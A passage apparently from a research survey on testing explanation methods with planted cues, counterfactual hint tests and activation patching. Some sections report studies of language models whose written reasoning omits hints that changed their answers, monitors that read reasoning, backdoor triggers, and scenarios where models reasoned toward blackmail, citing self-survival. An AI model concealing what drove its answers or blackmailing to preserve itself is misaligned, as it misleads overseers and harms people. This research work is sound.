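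They make similar objections to Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, but that benchmark has better evidence behind it. Yang and Kim pasted objects onto scenes so that every type of object appeared in every type of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the first network's accuracy from 91% to 10%, the level of guessing, and slightly raised the second's. Yang and Kim claim only that objects matter more to the first network than to the second, which is much easier to support than a claim that the second ignores objects altogether.

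Yang and Kim also trained scene classifiers on data in which a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in a varying number of other scenes. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it lowered accuracy on those forests from 97% to 78%, so the dog was necessary for about a fifth of them. The classifier could have always relied on the scene and ignored the dog, as Zhou and colleagues object, but the drop shows that it did not. The benchmark also assumes that a dog matters less the more scenes it appears in. The results only partly fit this assumption, because the drop stayed between 14 and 21 points while up to six of the ten scene types had dogs, and then almost vanished.

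Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested reliance directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They counted a model as relying on a cue only if adding the cue moved more than 85% of the model's other predictions to the associated class.

### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object to designing a dataset and then trusting that training will make the network use the intended features. They trained a network on just two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top-left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another near the lower-right edge. The network classified both images correctly, even when shown only the shapes near the edge. When shown only the central shapes, it got one of the two right, no better than guessing. It had ignored the central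 shapes, which were half of the features it was meant to use.

Two images show that this can happen, but not how often. A network that beats $p^*$ must use something in the marked region, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they also include the relabelled datasets among designs that offer no guarantee. They are right about the details, though, because a network trained to recognise squares might use only the corners, and its accuracy would not reveal this.

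Their solution is to choose every weight themselves. Their main network names the most common colour among the patches in an image. It detects each colour and then counts the pixels, using ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with 0. To check whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$, it computes

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

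The function $I_{>i}(x)$ equals 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>127}(x)$ from $I_{>126}(x)$ therefore gives 1 only when $x$ is exactly 127. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour. So Zhang and colleagues know that every pixel in the patches affects the output, that pixels of the same colour matter equally, and which pixels count for or against the answer.

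This knowledge lets them diagnose failures that a coarser test would miss. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. It failed their test with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey.

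Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check a popular substitute score, which inserts pixels in the order an explainer ranks them and records how the output changes. The score's ranking of explainers correlated at 0.42 with the ranking based on the known answer. When they made the network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlation fell to 0.02.

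The network that provides this certainty is unusual. Each colour detector jumps from 0 to 1 when a colour value changes by a single step out of 255, and is flat almost everywhere else. A gradient-based explainer could fail on such a function and still work on the smoother functions that training usually produces. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many weights as a small standard image classifier, but networks of similar size can compute in different ways.

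Zhang and colleagues accept that the hand-built network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they don't treat a pass as proof that an explainer works. They argue that one failure is enough to refute a claim that an explainer works on every model of a given class. The argument is valid, but few users need a method that works on every possible network. A failure on the hand-built network is better treated as a reason to test the same explainer on a network trained in the ordinary way on a relabelled dataset, although the known answer there is less detailed.

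### What the early tests found

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, using labels assigned by coin flip and images altered with one of five marks, including a watermark, blurred edges and a stripe of noise. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy on 200 test images, which would be practically impossible without using the mark. An ideal explainer would have placed nearly all of its attribution in the marked region. SHAP did best of the five explainers tested, placing an average of 69% there, compared with the 40% expected from random attribution because the regions covered 40% of the image. The explainers often detected a watermark when it was present but not when its absence was the evidence.

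They also tested *attention*, a set of weights by which some networks combine information from different words. Researchers sometimes read these weights as an explanation. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it had to be using these words. The words made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention, with an average of 10.3% over eleven training runs.

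This result counts against reading attention as a list of important words. But it doesn't show that the weights have no effect on the output, because this network mixes information from the surrounding text into its representation of each word before it applies attention. Weight on "beer" may therefore carry information about the "the" before it.

Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those alone, did much better. Most picked out the deciding words almost perfectly. But when Zhou and colleagues added grammatical articles unrelated to the label, the models often selected some of those too.

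Results from Bastings and colleagues show how much an explainer's score depends on the network. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were planted, as a range over three datasets.

| Explainer | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words | BERT, one word | BERT, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
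| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

Gradient size is the best of these methods for BERT. Gradient times input is perfect for the LSTM on the easiest shortcut but poor for BERT. Averaging the many numbers in a word's gradient, instead of measuring the gradient's overall length, cut the scores for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Each result comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little, but these are large. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers first try their explainer on a model trained so that it must use a known cue. These results suggest that the dry run should use the same type of network as the real model, and a cue at least as complex as the one developers suspect the real model uses.

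### Tests with planted cues since 2024

Later benchmarks plant cues in other ways. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use backdoors, small trigger patterns that a network learns to respond to during training. Other researchers train known behaviours into language models. Some newer tests also cover explanations in words. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds image classifiers that rely strongly or weakly on a chosen attribute and asks an AI agent to describe what they depend on. At both levels of reliance, the agent's descriptions predicted the classifiers' behaviour better as it revised them.

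A common design is to train a series of networks on data in which the planted cue becomes steadily more frequent. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a patch to a growing share of dog pictures. As the share rose, the networks recognised fewer dogs without the patch and fewer ships with it, and the explainer under test placed more of its attribution on the patch. The dog results show that the patch had become necessary for some pictures, and the ship results suggest that it had become sufficient for others. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block in anything from none to all of the training images. Its explainer gave less credit to real features, such as objects, as the networks' accuracy on clean images fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets.

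*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) tests networks that separate horses from zebras, with a watermark on some of the zebras. With a quarter of the training images watermarked, the heat maps suggested heavier reliance on the watermark than the accuracy check did. The watermark ranked about second of twelve image segments in importance, but accuracy had changed by only 3.6%. At the highest share of watermarked images, the network used only the watermark, scoring 100% on marked images and 50% on clean ones.

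The paper interprets the early high rank as a warning sign that did not show up in accuracy. This is plausible, since a network that can use either stripes or a watermark loses little accuracy when the watermark is removed. But the heat maps might also have exaggerated the watermark's role because of its sharp edges.

In all three studies, the cue becomes more common as it becomes more predictive, so a rising score across the networks cannot be attributed to either change alone. A rise is better evidence if some of the networks were trained on data where the cue was just as common but predicted nothing, like the half-and-half networks of Clark and colleagues.

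Some recent designs still depend on what the network is expected to learn. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded picture-book scenes and treats the region covered by the shape as the correct explanation, because one can "reasonably assume" that the network uses it. Even if the scene doesn't help predict the label, the network may need only a corner of the shape. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) pastes clothing onto photographs and adds a shortcut (a patch, background or tint) that matches the type of clothing 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. The clothing itself always predicts the label, so $p^*$ is 1 and no level of accuracy can prove that a network uses the shortcut. The design therefore includes a second test set with random shortcuts, on which a network that depends on them should do worse.

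Clark and colleagues also found that an explainer's score can depend on how the image is stored. They retrained their networks with the colour scale reversed, so that bright pixels had low values. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well. But three of the five explainers (integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation) gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, even in networks that had learned to use the watermark. A likely reason is that these methods in effect multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, or by its distance from a baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that this version of relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient times input in some networks. A bright watermark stored as numbers close to 0 would then receive little importance, however much the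 network relied on it.

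## Changing the input and watching the answer

To plant a cue, researchers have to train the model themselves. If the model already exists, they can instead change the cue in an input and see whether the output changes. Two inputs that differ only in the cue, such as the same X-ray with and without a hospital stamp, form a *counterfactual pair*.

Comparing the model's outputs for the original and edited inputs gives the total effect of the edit. A hint in a question, for example, may change a language model's answer directly or by changing the reasoning it writes first, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these. A researcher can run the same model on both inputs, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, one pair of outputs is enough to tell whether the edit changed the output. But language models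 usually choose their words partly at random, so two outputs may differ by chance. Researchers therefore need to run each input repeatedly and compare how often each answer appears.

Removing a cue can fail to reveal that a model relies on it if another cue is enough to produce the same answer, as in the OR model. Researchers therefore also need to try adding the cue.

### Adding a cue to images

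Adebayo and colleagues used counterfactual pairs to sort image classifiers before testing explainers on them. They took images without the cue that a model did not already assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured what share moved to that class. They call this share the *spurious score*. If $f(x)$ is the class the model chooses for image $x$, $x + c$ is the same image with the cue added, and $j$ is the cue's class, then

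$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x+c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If a model puts 200 unstamped X-rays in other classes, and adding a stamp moves 180 of them to "pneumonia", its score is 0.9.

Adebayo and colleagues trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, using a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues. A score above 0.85 counted as reliance. A model that scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class served as a *negative control*, meaning that any explanation of it that credits the cue should be a false alarm.

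A score above 0.85 shows only that the cue is sufficient on most images. The ideal explanation still gives the cue all the credit, as in the earlier test with birds and dogs. A score below 0.1 doesn't rule out an effect of the tag, which might still change the predicted probabilities without changing the class.

The controls exposed a serious problem. Adebayo and colleagues ran both kinds of model on images with the tag, then compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. Their similarity measure is close to 0 for two random images. They treat 0.5–0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

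| Explainer | Hand X-rays, reliant model | Hand X-rays, control | Dogs, reliant model | Dogs, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals. On the dog photographs, the control's maps resembled the ideal almost as closely as the reliant model's maps did, and with plain gradients they resembled it more closely. Guided backpropagation would have looked best in a test without controls, but it also had the highest false-alarm scores. Part of its advantage may come from the similarity measure, which compares whole images and so may reward a map that is blank outside the tag.

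Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some received a warning about possible spurious cues. Without the warning, the median rating of a reliant classifier was 4 when participants saw only its predictions and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. With the warning, only TCAV brought the median below the midpoint, to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names in advance. Participants who saw the most influential training images gave both the reliant and normal classifiers a median rating of 3, with or without the warning.

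The explanations made people somewhat less confident in a faulty model, but rarely enough for them to reject it. TCAV's advantage also helps little when someone doesn't yet suspect a particular cue.

### Hints for language models

For language models, the usual cue is a hint about the answer to a question. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this kind of test. Turpin and colleagues added features that favoured one answer, such as a pattern in where the correct option appeared in earlier examples. The models' answers followed these features, but their written reasoning did not mention them.

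*Lie to Me* applies what has become the usual procedure to 498 questions with four options each:

1. Ask the model the question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a hint towards one of the three wrong options, chosen at random.
3. Count the hint as influential if the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted one.
4. In those cases, judge whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

Across twelve models and five kinds of written hint, there were 10,276 influential cases, about 34% of the runs with those hints. The third step is the validator, and the fourth step depends entirely on it.

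### Answers that would have changed anyway

Suppose a model picks option B 20% of the time, and a hint towards B has no effect. The rule still counts the hint as influential whenever the run without the hint gives another option and the run with it gives B. This happens in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of trials. In those trials, an accurate explanation would fail because it would not mention the hint.

Now suppose the hint works and raises the rate of B to 40%. The rule counts 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of trials as influenced, but some of those answers would have been B anyway. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how much the frequencies can reveal about this. Pearl's probability of necessity, defined earlier, is here the chance that a hinted B would have been another answer without the hint. Let $p_1$ be the rate of B with the hint and $p_0$ the rate without it. Since researchers decide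 when to add the hint, no outside factor can distort the comparison, and

$$\frac{\max(0,\, p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; \text{probability of necessity} \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\, 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

For rates of 40% and 20%, the lower limit is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.4 = 50% and the upper limit is 100%. At least half of the hinted B answers needed the hint, and possibly all of them did.

The range is wide because the two rates don't show which individual answers changed. Suppose the model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and, without the hint, answers B when the number is below 0.2. If the hint makes it answer B for any number below 0.4, half of its B answers with the hint would have been B anyway. If the hint instead makes it answer B only for numbers above 0.6, none of them would have been. In both cases, the model answers B 40% of the time with the hint. Tian and Pearl prove that the lower limit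 is exact if the hint never turns a B into something else, as in the first case.

The two runs in a real test usually don't share a random number. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) analyses systems whose randomness is intrinsic, so asking what would otherwise have happened means making a fresh draw. With no hidden factors, the probability of necessity is then $1 - p_0$, or 80% in this example. It would also be 80% for the hint that had no effect, because the formula doesn't include $p_1$. The probability that the hint is both necessary and sufficient is $p_1(1 - p_0)$ in this framework, which gives the 32% and 16% that the usual rule counts. The rule therefore measures a well-defined probability, but a hint with no effect can still score above zero.

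The lower limit is the safer basis for scoring explanations, since it gives a useless hint no credit. Courts have used a similar standard. They have held an exposure responsible for a disease if it more than doubles the risk, because the probability of necessity is then above 50%.

Average rates can also hide what happens on individual questions. Suppose a hint raises the rate of B answers from 0% to 80% on half of the questions and lowers it from 40% to 0% on the other half. The averages are again 20% without the hint and 40% with it, and from these we can conclude only that at least half of the hinted B answers needed the hint. The rates for each question show that all of them did.

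This problem affects *Lie to Me* less than the example suggests. Its hints point to a random wrong option, and a model that answers wrongly without a hint would pick that option a third of the time. The rate of chance hits can therefore be at most about a third of the model's error rate. For Qwen3.5-27B, which got 15.4% of questions wrong, the limit is about 5% of runs, far below the 44.6% in which hints counted as influential. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, which got 32.3% wrong, the limit is about 11%, compared with 26.3%.

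In the worst case, then, the hint would have had no influence in about two-fifths of OLMo's cases. If OLMo's reasoning never mentioned the hint in those cases, its corrected mention rate would be 96% rather than 57%. The same correction would raise Qwen's rate only from 68% to 77%, putting OLMo ahead of Qwen. The true error is probably much smaller, because the models ran at a temperature of 0, which picks the most likely word at each step. But each model answered each unhinted question only once, and the comparison reused that answer for every hint, so it cannot measure how often a model's answer changes when the same question is repeated.

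### More reliable hint tests

The most direct remedy is to ask each question many times. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B 100 times on each question with a hint and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. If the starting pool is large, some questions can still pass this threshold by chance. When the true rate is 20% both with and without the hint, a gap that large appears about 3% of the time.

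Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, show how much a second check can matter. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, ten times each, and flagged pairs where accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. They then repeated the test with many more responses for the eight models with the fewest flagged pairs. On average, only 76% of those pairs still qualified, because selecting extreme results from small samples picks up some that are extreme by chance.

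Repeated sampling doesn't show why an answer changed, and it adds little at a temperature of 0, where a model gives nearly the same response each time. On a difficult question, any extra text might change the answer. Researchers can test for this with an irrelevant hint, such as a statement that a professor found the question interesting. If that moves 6% of answers to B and the real hint moves 30%, up to 6 of the 30 points may be unrelated to the real hint's recommendation. A hint towards C is another useful control, because if any extra text can change answers, this hint would also move some to B.

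The open-ended questions in *CRoS* make it much less likely that a model's answer will match a hint by chance. One question asked for the probability of getting exactly two heads in six coin flips. Without a hint, the model correctly answered 0.234375. When the prompt contained metadata with the false answer 0.24609375, the model wrote out the correct multiplication but gave the false number as the result. We don't need 100 runs to conclude that the metadata influenced that answer.

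*CRoS* also hints only at wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly, so a switch cannot be an improvement in its reasoning. But the results may not apply to helpful hints. According to *Lie to Me*, Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. A test that uses only wrong hints could therefore greatly overstate how often a model mentions what influenced it.

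### Edits that change more than the cue

A counterfactual pair isolates a cue only if nothing else changes, which is hard to arrange in text. One of the hints in *Lie to Me* moves the target answer to position A, which also moves other answers. A similar problem affects the opposite questions that Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200, although the answers should be opposite.

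The contradiction shows that something is wrong with the model's reasoning, but not which cue is responsible. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect a bias towards "yes" or "no" that depends on the form of the question. They acknowledge that the new wording might instead lead the model to recall different facts. Two findings support the bias explanation. They found systematic biases across groups of similar questions, and probes could partly detect these biases in the model's internal activity before it began to reason.

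Changing some cues takes more than a one-word edit. Changing an applicant's gender, for example, may mean changing a noun and several pronouns together. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore edit *concepts* instead of words. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age and personal qualities, but never gender.

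Their full method uses a second language model to list the concepts in a question, suggest other values for each one and write the edited questions. They then sample the target model's answers several times. If $V$ is the set of alternative values for concept $C$, and $x_{C \to v}$ is the question with $C$ changed to $v$, the effect of the concept is

$$\text{effect}(C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\text{answer} \mid x_{C \to v}) \,\|\, P(\text{answer} \mid x)\big)$$

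$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For the nursing example it is 0.42. Because a few samples give noisy estimates, Matton and colleagues fit a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts in other questions. This helps if a concept such as gender has an effect of similar size throughout a dataset, but it could obscure a case in which the model being tested behaves unusually.

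They score explanations by the correlation between each concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it. With this method, they found that explanations from three models masked the influence of social bias or safety measures on one task and made misleading claims about medical evidence on another. But the correlation doesn't measure how often the explanations cite the concepts overall. If three concepts have effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the explanations cite them 10%, 5% and 0% of the time, the score is a perfect 1 even though 90% of the explanations omit the concept with the largest effect.

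The method also assumes that each concept can change while the others stay fixed. If an applicant is 54 and has 30 years of experience, changing only the age to 26 creates an impossible person, and changing both no longer isolates the effect of age. *CEBaB* (2022), an earlier benchmark for the effects of real-world concepts on language models, used crowdworkers to make the edits. People may notice such contradictions more reliably than a program, but they cannot remove the dependence between concepts like age and experience.

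An impossible applicant is an *off-distribution input*, unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's reaction might show how it handles strange inputs instead of what it normally relies on. A strange edit can also have too little effect. Macar and colleagues tested this in scenarios where a model reasons about whether to blackmail someone or expose private information. They edited its reasoning by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Sentences written by hand or copied from another context had average effects near zero. Sentences the model produced from the same starting point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences failed to change even the next few lines of reasoning 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model's own.

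The better method is *resampling*. Researchers cut the reasoning off at some point, let the model continue from there many times, and compare continuations that begin with different sentences. This resembles a randomised experiment because each new sentence depends only on the preceding text and chance. The comparison is imperfect because sentences can differ in more than one way. For example, a sentence that expresses doubt may also introduce a new fact or plan.

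Macar and colleagues used resampling to test one reason that models gave for blackmail, their own survival. Deleting such a statement often fails because the model soon writes something similar, so the researchers resampled repeatedly until the idea did not return. Its absence barely changed the decision, with a divergence of about 0.001–0.003 on a similar scale to the one above. Statements that set out a plan had a larger effect. This suggests that the models' statements about survival did not accurately explain the blackmail. But responses in which the idea never returns may differ in other ways, and Macar and colleagues do not consider the result definitive.

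### What an omitted hint means

When a hint has been shown to influence an answer, researchers still have to decide what its absence from the model's written reasoning means. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the written reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint, finding that at least 80% of the texts omitted a hint that had changed the answer. They then offered three kinds of evidence that these texts might still reflect the model's reasoning.

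For texts that omitted the hint, replacing the whole text with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60%. Another method trains the model to forget individual steps of its reasoning. In Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that this method could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer. These results show that the text, or knowledge expressed in it, affects the answer, but not that a reader would learn the right reasons from it.

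The second argument relies on repeated sampling. If a text omits the hint only because it is a short summary, another attempt might include it. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses that gave the hinted answer would mention the hint. With 16 responses, this chance was roughly the 90% mentioned earlier for one model and a hint attributed to a professor. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra responses made little difference for hints in metadata or marked by black squares.

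The 90% figure could hold even if most responses omit the hint. If each response independently mentions the hint with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is $1 - (1-p)^{16}$. This reaches 90% when $p is about 13%, so each response could have an 87% chance of omitting the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas their curves rise steeply for one and stay almost flat for the others. But the same formula can produce both patterns if $p$ differs between kinds of hint. When $p$ is 0.1%, the chance after 16 responses is only 1.6%.

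Their third argument is stronger. They split the effect of the hint into a direct part and a part that passes through the written reasoning. Let $p_h(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning it produced. Averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

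The indirect effect of the professor hint was clearly above zero in all three small models, even though the reasoning texts never mentioned the hint. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on. In Qwen-3-32B, however, the reasoning produced by metadata hints made the hinted answer less likely.

Macar and colleagues found something similar by moving parts of such reasoning into prompts without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices about which facts to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often with a hint.

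This evidence supports one part of Zaman and Srivastava's case, that an omitted hint doesn't prove the stated steps played no role in the answer. But it also makes the omission more worrying for anyone monitoring a model through its text, because every sentence may look reasonable while the argument as a whole favours the hinted answer. Even if the text is just incomplete rather than unfaithful, a reader can't tell from it whether a professor's opinion decided the answer. Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests are a useful measure of what models report.

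The labels on individual texts in their data are also unreliable. The language model that judged whether each text mentioned the hint found only 31% of the true mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. These errors nearly cancel in the total, with about 86 reported mentions for every 100 real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first set of tests using only texts without any words from the hint, and their conclusions did not change.

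Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, offer a way to decide how complete a text needs to be. A second model, the monitor, reads a question with a cue, along with the target model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts what the target model would answer without the cue. A text can leave out anything that doesn't matter for this prediction. To give equal weight to missed influences and false alarms, they score the monitor by

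$$\sqrt{\text{share of real influences detected} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

A monitor that catches 90% of real influences but also reports an influence in 60% of the cases without one scores only 0.6. A model therefore gains little by attributing every answer to the hint. Hase and Potts also run a monitor that sees the answer but not the reasoning, to measure how much the reasoning contributes. Training models on this task raised the monitor's score by about 35 percentage points, but the gain did not extend to cues against an answer.

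This approach tests explanations the way a monitor would use them, but it still depends on knowing when the cue mattered. Hase and Potts use questions with only two options, so any change of answer is clearly towards or away from the cue. But an answer that changes by chance must then land on the other option, so with only one run with the cue and one without, an unstable answer is especially likely to be mistaken for one the cue influenced.

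## Intervening inside the model

A counterfactual pair can show that a cue changes the output, but not how the cue produces that change inside the model. Adding a stamp to an X-ray may change the answer to "pneumonia" without revealing which internal representation carried the stamp's effect. Researchers need to know this if an explainer describes internal activity. They also need it to distinguish mechanisms that give the same output for every input, like the OR model and the program that checks the lungs only when it finds no stamp.

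An internal intervention changes the model's activity partway through the calculation without changing the input. A probe can show only that this activity encodes the stamp. If changing the activity affects the output in the same way as adding or removing a stamp, that is evidence that the model uses that encoding.

### Copying activity from one run to another

*Activation patching* copies activity from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a question about landmarks:

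1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activity of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activity with the saved values.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If it does, the component can carry the information that decides the city. In a language model, the component might be an attention head, which moves information between word positions, or an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. It might also be the *residual stream*, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

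What the experiment tests depends on the two inputs. Many studies use sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Swapping the first two names tests how the model uses their order, while replacing one with a random name tests how it picks the right name over an unrelated one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore fixes the pairs of inputs in advance, so that different methods test the same thing.

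Researchers could instead set the component to zero or add noise to it, but then the model may receive values that no input would produce. Copied values come from a real run, but the combination can still be strange because one component has activity from the Eiffel Tower input while the others have activity from the Colosseum input.

### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis measures how much of a cue's effect passes through a chosen component. Let $x_0$ be the input without the cue and $x_1$ the input with it. Let $M(x)$ be the component's normal activity on input $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ the output on input $x$ when a researcher sets the component to $m$. Then

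$$\text{total effect} = Y(x_1, M(x_1)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0))$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(x_0, M(x_1)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(x_1, M(x_0)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0))$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researcher runs the model on the unstamped X-ray and patches in the component's activity from the stamped one. The direct effect is the effect the stamp still has when the component's activity is kept as it was on the unstamped X-ray. The formulas for written reasoning in the previous section have the same form, with the text in place of the component.

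The two effects don't always add up to the total. Suppose a stamp changes the output from 0 to 1 by two routes, one through the component and one around it. The last column shows how much the output falls when the researcher resets the component to its unstamped activity but leaves the stamp in place. This fall equals the total effect minus the direct effect.

| How the routes combine | Total | Indirect | Direct | Fall after reset |
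|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Patching a component's activity from a stamped run into an unstamped run tests whether the component is sufficient to produce the stamp's effect, while resetting that activity in a stamped run tests whether the component is necessary. Using only one test can miss a component that the other would find.

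This may explain a puzzling result from Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by blocking the answer's access to that text and computing the divergence between the answer probabilities before and after. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged that 89.4% of the texts from Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence, against 54.3% from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. But blocking the text changed Qwen's answer probabilities less than DeepSeek's.

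Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is biased, and they prefer one based on gradients, which ranked the models in the same order as the judges did. But Qwen may have had the hint twice, in the question and in its own reasoning, with either copy being enough. The reasoning text would then have been unnecessary, as the measure indicated, while still being open about the hint, as the judges found.

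### When other components compensate

Some components do nothing in a normal run but become active when another component fails. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues, who found such backups in large language models and showed that these backups can make patching miss a component that matters.

Suppose attention head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and head B, in a later layer, adds nothing. When a researcher disables A, B starts to add 2.5. The score falls by only 0.5, so A looks almost irrelevant even though it added 3 in the original run.

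Disabling both heads lowers the score by the full 3 points, but doesn't show which head the model relied on. A better test disables A while holding B at its original activity, which also lowers the score by 3 points. This test follows Halpern's 2015 definition of causation, with B in the role of Billy's rock.

If A normally works by sending information to a later head C, holding every later component fixed would block that effect too. Researchers therefore need some idea of which components are backups and which normally carry A's effect.

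Components can also work only as a group, so testing them one at a time can miss them. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for the part of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that records which of two names came first. In the layer where this information mainly appears, they trained a separate direction for each attention head. Copying activity along any one of these directions produced none of the expected answers, while copying it along a direction in the layer's combined attention output produced about 48% of them.

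### Erasing a concept

Instead of copying activity, researchers can remove the information about a cue from it. *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, trains a linear probe to detect a property and then deletes the direction that the probe uses. If $h$ is the activity and $w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activity is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The procedure then trains another probe on what remains and deletes that probe's direction too, repeating these steps until no linear probe can predict the property better than guessing. If the model's output changes, the property may have been necessary for the original output.

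The danger is that the deleted directions also hold other information. Let $C$ stand for the stamp and $T$ for the cloudy lung, as before, but suppose the two are unrelated. A model represents each image with two numbers, and its output is the second:

$$h = (C + T,\; T), \qquad f = T$$

The output doesn't depend on the stamp at all. A probe can still detect the stamp perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first. Deleting the direction it uses gives

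$$h' = \left(T + \tfrac{C}{2},\; T + \tfrac{C}{2}\right)$$

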